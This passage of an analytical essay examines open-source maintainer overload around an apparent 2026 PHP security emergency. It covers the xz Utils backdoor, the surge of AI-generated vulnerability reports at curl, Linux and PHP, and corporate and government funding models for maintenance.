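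But the claim is roughly right for the servers that do get PHP from Surý. If he had been unreachable on 21 October, their administrators would have had to build PHP themselves, switch suppliers during the emergency, or stay exposed. PHP has several people in this position, including Mathur, each of whom matters enormously to one group of users. PHP is still better staffed than many projects. *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026) covers a report that found that almost half of the most important open-source software depends on one or two people who earn little for maintaining it.

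A salary for Surý might not change much, since he already has a full-time job and does the packaging anyway. Paying a second person to learn the system and share control of the repository would do more to protect his users. Choosing that person would be the hard part. Any competent packager could probably have built the October fix within hours, because the source code is public, but administrators would have had to run a stranger's software on their servers with full privileges. They accept Surý's packages because he has been making good ones for years.

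### What happened to xz Utils

Attackers can exploit this kind of trust, and in 2024 somebody nearly did so on a very large scale through XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in almost every Linux system. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone. In 2022, people hardly anyone knew began complaining on the project's mailing list that he was too slow and should hand over some control. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that this was an unpaid hobby project.

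A contributor using the name Jia Tan seemed to be the solution. Jia Tan had been sending useful patches since 2021, and Collin gradually gave this contributor more responsibility, including the right to publish releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Many investigators suspect that the people who complained in 2022 were working with Jia Tan or were the same person under other names. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the backdoor.

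Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. He warned the public on 29 March 2024, before the backdoored versions had reached most of the stable Linux systems that companies run. Freund was paid as an engineer, but his job did not include looking for backdoors in compression software.

The breaches in October 2026 were much less sinister. Calif made a mistake, and Chainguard acted openly and gave its reasons, whereas Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust in order to abuse it. Still, Collin and PHP's packagers both did work that huge numbers of strangers needed, and had few people to share it with. An overworked maintainer has good reason to accept help and little time to check who is offering it, so overwork is a security problem even when no known flaw is waiting for a fix.

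If Collin had been paid for his time, he might have felt less need to hand over control. A funder could also have paid somebody to review the releases, including the test files in which Jia Tan hid part of the malicious code. Hiring a helper through an organisation like the PHP Foundation adds a modest check, because the organisation signs a contract and sends the money to a bank account. But a patient attacker with a government's resources could probably get past that check. Jia Tan's patches were good enough to convince Collin and might well have convinced a hiring committee.

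## What AI-generated reports do to a maintainer's workload

Lasse Collin was overworked before AI tools could find vulnerabilities. Since 2025, these tools have given maintainers of other projects much more work, because they make security reports easy to write but do much less to help maintainers check them.

### Why checking costs more than reporting

Anyone can now point an AI model at an open-source program, ask it for vulnerabilities and send the maintainers whatever it writes. The model often supplies a reproducer as well, a small program that triggers the fault. Writing one used to be a complicated part of the reporter's job, but Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that it is now "just a prompt or two". Daniel Stenberg founded and still leads curl, a program and library for transferring data, which has perhaps thirty billion copies in phones, cars, televisions and servers.

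Responding to reports is slower than producing them, because people still do the triage and write the patches and advisories. A report is typically hundreds of lines long and repetitive, and for each real flaw maintainers also have to work out when it entered the code. In May, Stenberg said in *The pressure* (2026) that security reports were taking up almost all his working days. In slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he estimates that each report takes hours to days. He adds that better reports take longer, although the repair is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw.

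A bad report may take as much of a maintainer's time as a valid one. Daubois, of PHP's security team, says that ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug.

Stenberg's slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a company's application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reading them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan, before any fixes. Contrast sells security software, so it may have an interest in making an AI scan on its own look expensive, and the 30 minutes is Contrast's assumption. But even at three minutes per finding, the labour would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

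### How PHP's queue could grow without end

Between 1 July and 14 October 2026, according to Daubois, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that did not describe vulnerabilities, duplicated other reports or could not be reproduced. The team averaged about one CVE and seven closed reports a week, and a backlog remained.

Adding the two numbers gives only a rough count of reports, because CVEs and reports do not match one to one. Several reports can describe the same flaw, as happened with PHP2Shell, and one report can describe several flaws. Some of the CVEs probably came from reports sent before July. Both numbers cover only reports the team had finished handling, so the total may be lower than the number received. They leave out reports that the team had confirmed but not yet fixed, which on 14 October included those describing the two PHP2Shell flaws.

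PHP has not published how many hours a report takes, so every figure for hours below is an assumption. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report to curl occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each. That gives a plausible range of 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. Suppose PHP's team has 40 hours a week for reports and receives eight reports a week. If each report takes *H* hours, the team can finish at most 40/*H* a week, and the backlog grows by 8 − 40/*H* reports a week when *H* is above five.

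| Assumed hours per report | Hours needed each week | Reports finished each week | Added to the backlog in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 48 | 6.7 | 69 |
| 8 | 64 | 5 | 156 |
| 12 | 96 | 3.3 | 243 |

At five hours a report, the team has just enough time on average, but reports arrive in bursts, and the team cannot save the spare hours of a quiet week for a busy one. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where arrivals and handling times are both random, the average number of reports waiting or in progress is *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the team's time in use. At four hours a report, *u* is 0.8 and the average is four reports. At 4 hours 45 minutes, *u* is 0.95 and the average is 19. At five hours, *u* is 1, so there is no stable average and the queue tends to keep growing.

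Getting more reports has the same effect as spending longer on each one. A team that needs four hours per report and copes comfortably with eight a week will fall behind by six a week if sixteen arrive, or 312 in a year. In practice, before a year had passed, its members would skim reports, work evenings, neglect the rest of the project or stop taking reports. Daubois doesn't say whether PHP's backlog is growing, so we can't tell which row of the table is closest to PHP's situation.

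An average also combines false reports with true ones, which can take very different amounts of work. Suppose a false report takes three hours and a true one takes 19, including writing the patch, adapting it for older releases and publishing the advisory. Seven false reports and one CVE would then take 40 hours, nearly half of them for the CVE. If two of the eight reports were true, the total would be 56 hours. A project can reduce the work from false reports by making them harder to submit or quicker to reject, but when a report is true, somebody has to fix the code. Curl has received large numbers of both.

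### Curl's false reports

In the first half of 2025, curl received about two security reports a week. Stenberg counted around 20% of them as "AI slop" and only about 5% as genuine vulnerabilities. In one example from his slides, the supposedly faulty function did not exist, and the crash and the debugging session showing it were invented. By early 2026 he estimated that slop made up 30–70% of submissions, though he said the exact rate was hard to assess.

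Bad reports burden some maintainers more than others. Stenberg works on curl full time and could spare three hours for one. Curl's security team had seven members, and he pointed out that some of the others might have only three hours a week for the project, so a single bad report could use up all of a colleague's curl time for the week.

According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open source, he first required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned reporters, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. Curl also had a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who find genuine vulnerabilities, and by July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 of them. That is a little over $1,100 each, not counting the hours spent on all the other reports. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

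AI was already useful to curl when skilled people used it. Stenberg (2026) writes in his blog archive, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, that the project fixed several hundred bugs in 2025 because of two AI-based code analysers, ZeroPath and Aisle.

### Better reports and more work

In February 2026 the curl project tried GitHub's private reporting form. Stenberg objected that GitHub emailed the full text of confidential reports, with no way to turn this off, and gave the security team nowhere to discuss them without the reporter. On 1 March the project went back to the reporting website HackerOne, but did not bring back the bounty.

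The reports that followed were much better. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and that curl was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day. At these rates, it was confirming about one vulnerability a week, up from one every ten weeks in early 2025, while the number of reports had grown three- or fourfold.

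Curl published nine CVEs in 2025. By mid-November 2026, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year.

Most of these flaws are minor. Curl grades severity as low, medium, high or critical, and in October it published its first high-severity flaw in three years. Its maintainers have considered dismissing everything graded low, but *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains why they can't. If a project refuses a CVE for a real vulnerability, the finder can appeal and another organisation will issue one. Stenberg and a few others also sell support for curl to customers who pay partly for secure releases. He rejects reports about combinations of settings that no real program would use, but someone has to study each report to identify them.

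In May, Stenberg, who usually works about 50 hours a week, wrote that he was working more than he ever had and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg says they felt relief within days and went back to reviewing new features and filling gaps in the documentation, work that security reports had pushed aside. He did not know whether attackers had benefited from the pause.

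The relief was temporary, and by 9 October curl had a record 24 vulnerabilities waiting for one release. Stenberg had also prepared fixes for three older versions. Later that month, about ten new reports arrived each day for several days running, according to his *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*. In response, the project made reports of low and medium severity public from 26 October so that more people could help with them. Stenberg concedes that this doesn't reduce the work each report needs, and that it gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw. Curl also limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time after a steep rise in AI-assisted ones. Stenberg suspects that the people submitting these sometimes did not understand their own changes.

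### Forty-five reports, graded

Curl's maintainers knew the origin of one batch of reports and judged every report in it, so their results give a cleaner measurement than the figures for ordinary submissions. In late October, a maintainer enrolled curl in OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November, an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg entered them as separate public issues over several days to lessen the impact, and the team then graded them (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

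Of the 45 reports, 41 described real faults, but only five of these (11% of all the reports) were vulnerabilities. The other 36 (80%) were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the reports sent to curl earlier in 2026. Of the remaining four reports, three described things that were not bugs, and one recommended replacing correct code with code that had the flaw it warned about. Some reports came with patches, a few of them almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Eleven of the bugs had still not been fixed on 18 November.

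This batch is too small to show that the rate differs from the 15–16% of the spring, because an underlying rate anywhere from about 5% to 24% could have produced five confirmed vulnerabilities. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the share. Vulnerabilities in curl are also hard to find, because people and machines have examined its code for decades.

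Other AI-assisted searches of curl have produced very different results. In June a security engineer from Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, finished a week of work on the code and sent 22 issues. Curl had accepted one as a vulnerability when Stenberg (2026) wrote *Daniel's week, June 12, 2026*. Engineers at Aisle spent about a year on curl and found flaws that led to 35 CVEs, more than any other group or person. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits the skilled people behind the tool, who also wrote dozens of changes to curl's code. How much work a report leaves for maintainers therefore seems to depend heavily on how much the people sending it have already done.

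### The Linux kernel and other projects

The Linux kernel has far more developers than curl or PHP and went through the same two stages. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, said in March 2026 that the kernel's private security list had received two or three reports a week two years earlier. The rate rose to about ten a week over the following year, an increase he attributed to slop. By March 2026, he said, the list was receiving five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to handle them.

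The kernel's security list does not pay for reports, yet its reports improved at about the same time as curl's. Better AI models are therefore probably a bigger reason for curl's improvement than the end of its bounty.

Duplicate reports also add to maintainers' work. People who run similar tools on the same code find the same bugs, and because the Linux security mailing list is private, the second finder can't see that somebody has already reported one. Maintainers then spend their time matching reports and pointing people to fixes merged weeks earlier. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in May that the list had become "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. The kernel's documentation now tells people to send bugs found with AI straight to the relevant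 maintainers and to treat them as public. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* adds that most of the bugs sent to the security team were ordinary ones that the finders had misclassified, which matches curl's experience.

The number of repairs has grown too. A Russian news report, *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), describes a graph by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel's stable versions. Versions 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 flaws with CVEs each, version 7.0 more than 1,000 and version 7.2 about 1,500. The graph counts flaws when they are fixed, and many of them were old, so it does not show that Linux is becoming less safe. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) explains that the kernel project gives out CVEs very freely, and almost any bug fix that touches on security can get one. That policy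 is not new, so it can't explain a threefold rise.

Stenberg asked other maintainers on social media whether they saw the same trend, and people from 27 other projects said yes, including Python, Django, Git and Wireshark. He calls the poll unscientific, and people with a problem are more likely to answer. According to his October slides, Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities in the spring of 2026, and Chrome fixed 127, up from 30. Those browsers have large paid teams, so a project with two volunteers might be much worse off even if it receives fewer reports.

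### The CVE count and GitHub's backlog

Services that many projects share are also under strain. Daubois reports that some projects wait weeks for GitHub to issue a CVE identifier, but the evidence is thin, since Daubois gives no figures and PHP doesn't use GitHub's queue. When an identifier is delayed, a maintainer with a working patch has to either hold it back or publish it without the identifier that security scanners rely on to tell users they need it.

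The number of CVEs worldwide has risen sharply. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 5,045 new vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. A higher figure of 13,000 in a single month circulated after the PHP emergency. It appeared in *L'EFF exige des entreprises qu'elles financent enfin l'open source*, an article on the French site Goodtech. The article covered *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026), a post by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that called on companies to contribute money and people.

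Other counts make the 13,000 believable. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, listed 57,883 CVEs for the first eight months of the year, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 18 November that the total had passed 100,000. If both used the same records, more than 42,000 appeared in the intervening eleven weeks, or about 16,000 every 30 days. The figure attributed to the EFF may therefore be low for the autumn as a whole.

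The 13,000 CVEs include flaws in commercial software, whose makers pay for the repairs, and flaws that people found without AI, so the total doesn't measure AI's discoveries or volunteers' workload. According to Zero Day Clock, the count has also grown partly because more organisations can now issue CVEs. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) avoids some of these problems by counting only flaws of high or critical severity from notable organisations. There were about 1,300 in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, so trivial bugs don't explain all of the growth.

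Each CVE also creates work for the people who run the software. After the kernel project published 432 CVEs in two days in July, Jan Schaumann, a security architect at the internet company Akamai, argued that checking them individually was becoming impractical. SC Media reports that he suggested updating every machine weekly instead, though he acknowledged that this would be hard for large organisations with long testing procedures.

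### How PHP uses AI in its own triage

PHP's security team has concluded that it can't keep up with incoming reports by hand, so it uses AI to help. Its main tool is Daybreak Red, an OpenAI system restricted to approved defenders. Daubois says the team uses it to check reports and sort the queue. It checks a report by following the attack code through the PHP engine and testing whether the claimed damage is possible. It also spots reports that reach the same root cause by different routes and suggests which ones to read first.

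People still make the decisions. A member of the team tries to reproduce every report before giving the reporter an analysis, and a person writes or reviews each patch. The team's written policy on what counts as a vulnerability speeds up some decisions by excluding, for example, faults in PHP's built-in web server and in applications that pass unchecked input to a database. Daubois asks reporters to read the policy first, then send the smallest script that triggers the fault and a plain account of what an attacker would gain. Reporters most often skimp on that account, which determines the severity.

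This division of labour gives AI the work where it should save the most time. Recognising repeat reports of a known fault is tedious for a person, and tracing attack code through a large C program is slow. In the table above, cutting the average time per report from six hours to four would let the team clear a queue that otherwise grows by 69 reports a year. Daubois gives no before-and-after figures, so nobody outside the team can tell whether AI saves that much. A person must also try to reproduce each report, which limits how much time better tools can save.

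There are good reasons to keep that requirement. Stenberg finds that AI tools, like human reporters, are bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity, so a security team that left these decisions to a model might repeat the reporters' mistakes. Sorting is also risky, because in 2024 a system that favours reports with proven impact might well have put the first signs of the out-of-memory flaw near the bottom of the queue, much as the team itself did.

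## The case that companies using the software should pay

The people who check PHP's security reports and repair its code need an income, and the PHP Foundation wants companies that run PHP to provide it. On the day of the emergency release, it promised in a post to explain "what we need from the organizations that depend on PHP". Hamerel passed on a later appeal for hosting companies, cloud providers and public institutions to pay according to how much they depend on PHP.

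### Why users should pay

Many companies earn money from PHP without having paid for it, and they lose money when it fails. *Meet bunny.net* (Barron, 2026) describes bunny.net, a European company that delivers and protects other companies' websites. Much of the traffic it handles comes from PHP sites, so a flaw in PHP is a problem for its customers. The company became a sponsor in June 2026, before the emergency. If enough companies became sponsors, each could pay very little.

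Some supporters also make a moral argument. An essay in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, argues that it is wrong to expect developers to give up time with their children to maintain software that earns profits for other people's companies. It adds that the pay should be steady, because programmers who are always looking for their next sponsor can't concentrate on the code.

A company can reasonably answer the moral argument by saying that it owes nothing, since PHP's authors chose to give the code away, but that doesn't make the company any safer. Hamerel argues more from self-interest, which is why her co-operative contributes developers' time as well as money to PHP.

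In the Electronic Frontier Foundation's October post, Quintin says companies should contribute both money and people, because a few volunteers maintain PHP in their free time. That description fits the packagers better than the three full-time Foundation developers who wrote the October fix. But those three are the best evidence for his conclusion, because donations paid for their time.

*PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks*, a PHP Architect podcast interview from 25 November, covers where the Foundation's money comes from and where it goes. It credits that funding with preparing PHP for the emergency, which overstates how ready PHP was, given the two-year delay. The interview ends with advice on convincing your boss, which is a real difficulty because the programmers who know how much a company depends on PHP rarely control its budget.

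Quintin's request for people is harder to meet than his request for money. Barron told Reuters, in the interview carried by The Express Tribune, that PHP was receiving nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, while the number of contributors had not doubled. PHP therefore needs reviewers more than it needs authors. A loaned engineer who doesn't know the engine would probably add to the review queue at first. Most companies could help more by sending money, or by testing new versions of PHP on their own websites and reporting what breaks.

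### Ways to pay

Companies can support maintainers in several ways, which differ in who controls the work and in how much damage a departing sponsor does.

| Way of paying | Who decides what gets done | What happens when the company stops |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsoring a foundation | The foundation, though contributors can reject its changes | The foundation loses income and may have to cut contractors |
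| Employing a maintainer | The employer, often with the maintainer | The maintainer may need a new job and leave the project |
| Lending staff time | The employer | The project loses the person, sometimes at short notice |
| Buying support | The customer and the supplier, by contract | The customer loses its right to help and the supplier loses revenue |
| Pledging a sum per developer | The company picks the projects, which usually decide how to spend the money | Each project it supported loses some income |

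#### Sponsorship

The PHP Foundation offers silver, gold and platinum memberships for $12,000, $24,000 and $100,000 a year. Sponsors mostly get publicity, such as a logo on the website, but even silver members get a seat on an advisory board. At the end of each year, the Foundation removes companies from the list if they have given less than their level requires.

Sponsorship spreads the risk of losing any one company, but less than the number of donors might suggest. According to Open Collective's *PHP Foundation*, the public record of its finances, the Foundation had collected about $2.88 million by April 2026. Automattic and JetBrains had given about $1 million of that, or 35%. FOSS Force (2021) reported at the launch that JetBrains planned to give $100,000 a year, and it has given close to that amount annually since. If JetBrains stopped, the Foundation would lose enough each year to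 pay one average contractor and part of another.

#### Employment and loans of staff

Maintainers employed directly by companies have written some of PHP's most important code. JetBrains' *The PHP Foundation* (2021) credits Zend, which has paid PHP developers for more than 20 years, with key contributions such as the PHP 7 engine. JetBrains employed Nikita Popov, one of PHP's most active developers. When he decided to move to another project in 2021, JetBrains and several other companies hurried to set up the Foundation, which they had been planning slowly. Maintenance by a group of contractors is less vulnerable to one person's resignation.

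An employer can also withdraw support without deciding to. The same essay, as Communications of the ACM printed it, warns that maintainers tend to be very able people whom employers like to put on other problems, so the time meant for open source gradually shrinks.

When a company lends staff to a project, the project may have to pay for the role once the loan ends. JetBrains supplied the Foundation's executive director until the Foundation hired its own in 2026. By April, Open Collective listed one payment for an executive director, of $7,916.67. If that was a month's pay, the role adds $95,000 a year to the Foundation's costs.

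Companies that lend developers also tend to choose work they need themselves. Les-Tilleuls.coop wrote FrankenPHP, a program for running PHP applications, and its developers still spend time on it. That work is useful to many people, but few companies have a business reason to lend a developer for two years to maintain PHP's memory management.

#### Support contracts

A support contract gives a company something that its competitors don't get for free, such as a promised response time or patches for an old version, so it is easier to justify to a finance director than a donation. But the supplier may keep most of the money. Zend, which sells PHP support, gave the Foundation $56,000 between January 2022 and April 2026, or about $13,000 a year, in addition to paying its own PHP developers.

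The Register's opinion piece *Open source isn't a tip jar* argues that nobody can live on one-off donations and that projects should charge for access instead. PHP's licence would make it easy to avoid a fee for the code itself. PHP could charge for early access to security fixes, but that would repeat the problem of Chainguard's early images with every release.

#### The Open Source Pledge

A company that joins the Open Source Pledge promises to pay maintainers at least $2,000 a year for each developer it employs. A company with six developers would owe $12,000, the price of a silver membership, and one with 50 would owe $100,000. PHP would get only part of this, because each company chooses which projects to support and probably uses hundreds.

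The number of developers is easy to check but a poor measure of how much a company depends on PHP. A hosting company with 30 developers might run a million PHP websites, while a bank with 3,000 might run none. The Foundation's request that companies pay according to their dependence is fairer in principle, but each company would have to work out its own share and has a reason to choose a low number.

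### What a small fee would raise

Suppose the Foundation asked 10,000 companies that use PHP for $500 a year each. Fees took 11.7% of donations in 2025, and at that rate the Foundation would keep about $442 of each payment. The table compares the resulting income with the $784,376 the Foundation spent that year.

| Companies that pay | Total paid | Left after fees | Share of 2025 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
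| 200 (2%) | $100,000 | $88,000 | 11% |
| 500 (5%) | $250,000 | $221,000 | 28% |
| 2,000 (20%) | $1,000,000 | $883,000 | 113% |
| 10,000 (100%) | $5,000,000 | $4,416,000 | 563% |

About 315 small payments would have closed the Foundation's 2025 deficit, and about 1,780 would have covered all its spending. Only 536 organisations and individuals gave anything that year. Small payments are also expensive to collect. A fundraiser paid $90,000 a year would have to bring in about 200 companies just to cover the salary. About 74 silver members would raise as much as 1,780 small payers, which helps to explain why the Foundation concentrates its benefits on larger sponsors.

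For each company, $500 is about the cost of one day's work by an administrator at $60 an hour. Many companies must have spent more than that on 21 October. Donating couldn't have saved them all of it, because even a well-funded PHP project would publish urgent fixes that somebody has to install. Donations can make emergencies rarer and better organised, but nobody has measured by how much.

The bigger problem is persuading companies to pay when they can let others do it. Judging by the Foundation's largest donors, appeals work best on companies that sell to PHP's users. The ten organisations that had given the most by April 2026 included JetBrains, Private Packagist (which hosts PHP code for companies), Tideways (which sells tools for finding slow PHP code) and Craft CMS (which makes a system for managing websites). None was a bank, newspaper or retailer, although many such businesses run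 PHP.

Some companies may not know that they depend on PHP. Marks's interview covers AI hiding which language people are using, and a company that has an AI tool build its website may never ask which language the tool used. Many companies probably learned from the emergency that they depend on it, which is a reason to expect more of them to pay.

### Did sponsorship rise after October?

It is too early to tell whether the emergency has brought in much more money. On 23 October, two days after the release, Open Collective listed 17 more monthly backers and three more monthly supporters than in April. At the minimum rates of $5 a month for backers and $100 for supporters, they would add $4,620 a year, and some of them probably joined before the emergency. Individuals and small firms usually choose these levels. A few large sponsors would add far more, but no published total shows whether any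 have signed up since.

The Foundation's launch is the best available precedent, because it also followed an alarm about PHP's maintainers. Roman Pronskiy of JetBrains expected about $300,000 a year, and WP Tavern's *PHP Foundation Gains Momentum with $280K Estimated Annual Budget on Open Collective* gave a slightly lower early estimate. Donations came to about $712,000 in roughly the first thirteen months and $479,000 in 2023, so the monthly average fell by about a quarter.

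This precedent is fairly encouraging. Even after the drop, donations were well above what Pronskiy had expected, so the alarm produced lasting support. But donations recovered in 2024 partly because Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund began giving public money that February. If the pattern repeats, some of the sponsors the Foundation gains this winter will leave by 2028, so it would be unwise to hire as if all of them will stay.

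The PHP Foundation could at least spend new money quickly. Barron had invited developers to apply for 2027 contracts, with priorities that included security and reviewing other people's changes. Applications closed on 20 October, the day before the release. In December 2025, the Foundation said it would like to add two developers who had applied that autumn, so it seems to have had suitable candidates before.

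### Who controls the money

Critics of corporate sponsorship worry that companies will use it to steer the project. The Foundation has some protection against this because contributors vote on changes to the language.

Votes decide what goes into the language but not which old faults contractors work on, so they protect better against unwanted features than against neglect. A sponsor that sells programming tools may care more about attractive new features than a bank would, and with a seat on the board it could influence the choice of contractors without asking for a particular change. There is no evidence that JetBrains or anyone else has done this.

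Donors can also get too little say. According to The PHP Foundation's *Impact and Transparency Report 2025*, one contractor spent part of that year writing a library for the kind of mathematics that AI programs use. This may be good for PHP, but a company that had donated to make its servers safer might have preferred another reviewer. Pronskiy told the Open Source Pledge in an interview that 80% of the developers' work was "just maintenance". That is reassuring if right, but the figure is a director's estimate and covers much more than security.

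A sponsor can require that its money be spent on security, as Alpha-Omega did with its grant. That makes neglect less likely but gives the sponsor more control, and a foundation with twenty such agreements would have little freedom to respond to unexpected events. A reasonable compromise would be for companies to fund a general purpose, such as reviewing and repairing code, and let the Foundation choose the tasks.

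### Famous and obscure projects

Donations also tend to go to well-known projects. PHP has a foundation, a sponsorship page and, since October, worldwide publicity. The maintainers of its Docker images have none of these, and neither do most of the small libraries that PHP applications use. A company that responded to the emergency by sponsoring PHP might give nothing to the supplier with the least support.

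Supporters of corporate funding reply that companies can find out which open-source packages they use. Software can list every package in an application, and a company that has joined the Open Source Pledge can use the list to divide its payments. But if it split $100,000 equally among 1,000 packages, each would get $100, enough to pay for an hour or two of work. Many maintainers with full-time jobs would have no use for that amount.

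Pooling the money would work better. The PHP Foundation's Ecosystem Security Team already helps the maintainers of many PHP libraries and applications, none of which could afford a security engineer alone. The Foundation said when it created the team that the team's lead would act as an intermediary between researchers and maintainers in urgent cases. If the salary is near $90,000, keeping that post beyond its six-month grant would cost about as much per year as one platinum membership, and it would help projects that no sponsor has heard of.

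## The case for public funding and legal duties

Governments use PHP too, and on 21 October many of them switched off their own websites. *Der Staat fährt schwarz* ("The state rides without a ticket"; Knebel, 2026) lists shutdowns at German federal agencies, at the ministries of the state of Hesse and in several towns and rural districts. The Dutch login system for public services, 32 British government services and the website of Australia's cyber security agency also went offline. Knebel, who advises German public bodies on digital services, writes that many public bodies took their sites offline but very few had ever paid to maintain the technology behind them.

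People who want governments to pay usually compare shared software to roads and bridges. At an event covered by Software Heritage, Adriana Groh, who runs Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, said that a society's infrastructure "isn't just made out of concrete". Kastl (2026), in *Wir stehen auf den Schultern vieler kleiner Giganten*, calls PHP a foundation of the digital commons and notes that even some network storage devices use it for their control pages.

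Taxes also avoid the problem of free riding. In the earlier example of an engineer who is paid $100,000 and saves 10,000 companies $50 each, a tax of $10 per company would cover the salary and leave every company $40 better off. Real taxes are less precisely targeted, so people who gain nothing from PHP would pay some of the cost.

The comparison with roads has limits. A road authority owns its roads and can order a repair, but nobody owns PHP, and its contributors can reject work that a government has paid for. Roads also mostly serve the country that builds them. If Germany pays for PHP, France gets the same fixes without paying, so governments can free ride on each other as companies do. There are far fewer governments than companies, though, and a large one may benefit enough to pay on its own. Buytaert, who founded Drupal, argues that public money should complement volunteers and sponsors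 rather than replace them.

### What Germany has paid for

Germany's economics ministry launched the Sovereign Tech Fund in October 2022, which later became part of the Sovereign Tech Agency. After the October 2026 emergency, the agency published the statement *PHP2Shell shows why critical open source needs investment at scale*. Borek and Linksvayer (2026) draw on it in *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* to argue that steady investment can also pay for preventive work, which makes future flaws less likely. They wrote for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation.

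The fund had €11.5 million in 2023 and €17 million in 2024, and Reinvantage puts its 2025 budget at €17 million as well. After two years, it had invested more than €23.5 million in over 60 technologies, an average of about €390,000 each (Groh and Krakenbürger, *The Sovereign Tech Fund*). The Sovereign Tech Agency lists €205,000 for the PHP Foundation across 2023 and 2024, under 1% of the total, and marks the investment as past. KDE, which makes desktop software for Linux, announced an investment of more than €1 million (KDE, 2026).

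A yearly budget of €17 million would fund roughly two dozen organisations that each spend as much as the PHP Foundation did in 2025. That is a lot for one government, but modern software relies on thousands of open-source projects. Real Instituto Elcano's *Can open source secure Europe’s digital infrastructure?* estimates that open-source components make up 70–90% of modern software. This reliance on so many projects is the best reason for the agency's call for "scale", though the agency would also gain from a bigger budget.

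Some of the money buys labour directly. The €205,000 was meant to address PHP's ageing infrastructure, missing documentation and difficulty bringing in new contributors. In *NH:STA Special Episode with PHP* (2026), Neighbourhoodie, a software company that the agency pays, describes the automation it set up for PHP's contributors and says it has returned to the project for a second round. The agency also uses public tenders. *Phpseclib*, a notice from the Publications Office of the EU, shows the agency seeking a contractor to work on phpseclib, a PHP library for encrypted communication. Few companies would sponsor such a library, because most don't know they use it.

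It is harder to tell how the agency decides what matters most. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (2024) examined the projects that the agency and an OpenSSF fund had supported, and concluded that neither security nor the projects' long-term survival fully explained the choices. The choices may still have been good, but PHP's maintainers would find it hard to predict whether they will get money again. Even so, other governments are interested in the model. A study for Austria's parliament, ÖAW's *Digitale Transformation der öffentlichen Verwaltung in Österreich* (2026), includes the agency in its chapter on opportunities and best practices.

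### Buying maintenance along with the software

Governments already spend far more on PHP applications than they give to PHP. Bergmann argues that European governments have already chosen PHP through their purchasing, mostly without anyone noticing. He rests his case on those choices rather than on the gap between Germany's €108 million website budget and the Foundation's income. Germany's shortlist for the website system contained only TYPO3 and Drupal, both written in PHP. The European Commission runs 770 websites on Drupal, and about 300,000 German federal employees have access to a file-sharing service built on Nextcloud, another PHP application.

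His restraint makes the argument stronger, because a government that has chosen PHP for years to come can hardly leave its upkeep to other people's donations, however the two budgets compare. Of the €108 million, €26.88 million is for developing and supporting the system over four years, or €6.72 million a year. Spending 3% of that on the open-source projects the system depends on would give them about €200,000 a year, nearly as much as the agency gave the PHP Foundation over two years. PHP would have to share the money with TYPO3, the database and many libraries.

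Knebel also wants public bodies to buy maintenance through tenders and contracts. A purchasing office could ask each bidder for a list of the open-source components in its product and a separate price for maintaining them. The winner would then have to show each year that it had paid the maintainers or had its own staff do useful work upstream. The list would also help in an emergency. Knebel warns that an authority without one can only shut its systems down, because it doesn't know which of them contain the faulty component.

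For tenders, Bergmann proposes a change to how officials score bids, a separate budget line for maintenance, and a 30-day rule for sending work upstream. The budget line would probably matter most, because ordinary price competition puts bidders who pay maintainers at a disadvantage. c't (2025), a German computer magazine, quotes the open-source entrepreneur Peer Heinlein on the "cuckoo" in the bidding process, a company that offers other people's software for less than it costs to make and gives the original developers no part in maintenance or support. The practice is legal, and the company may even send those developers its support questions. If every bidder had to include the same sum for maintenance, nobody could win by leaving it out.

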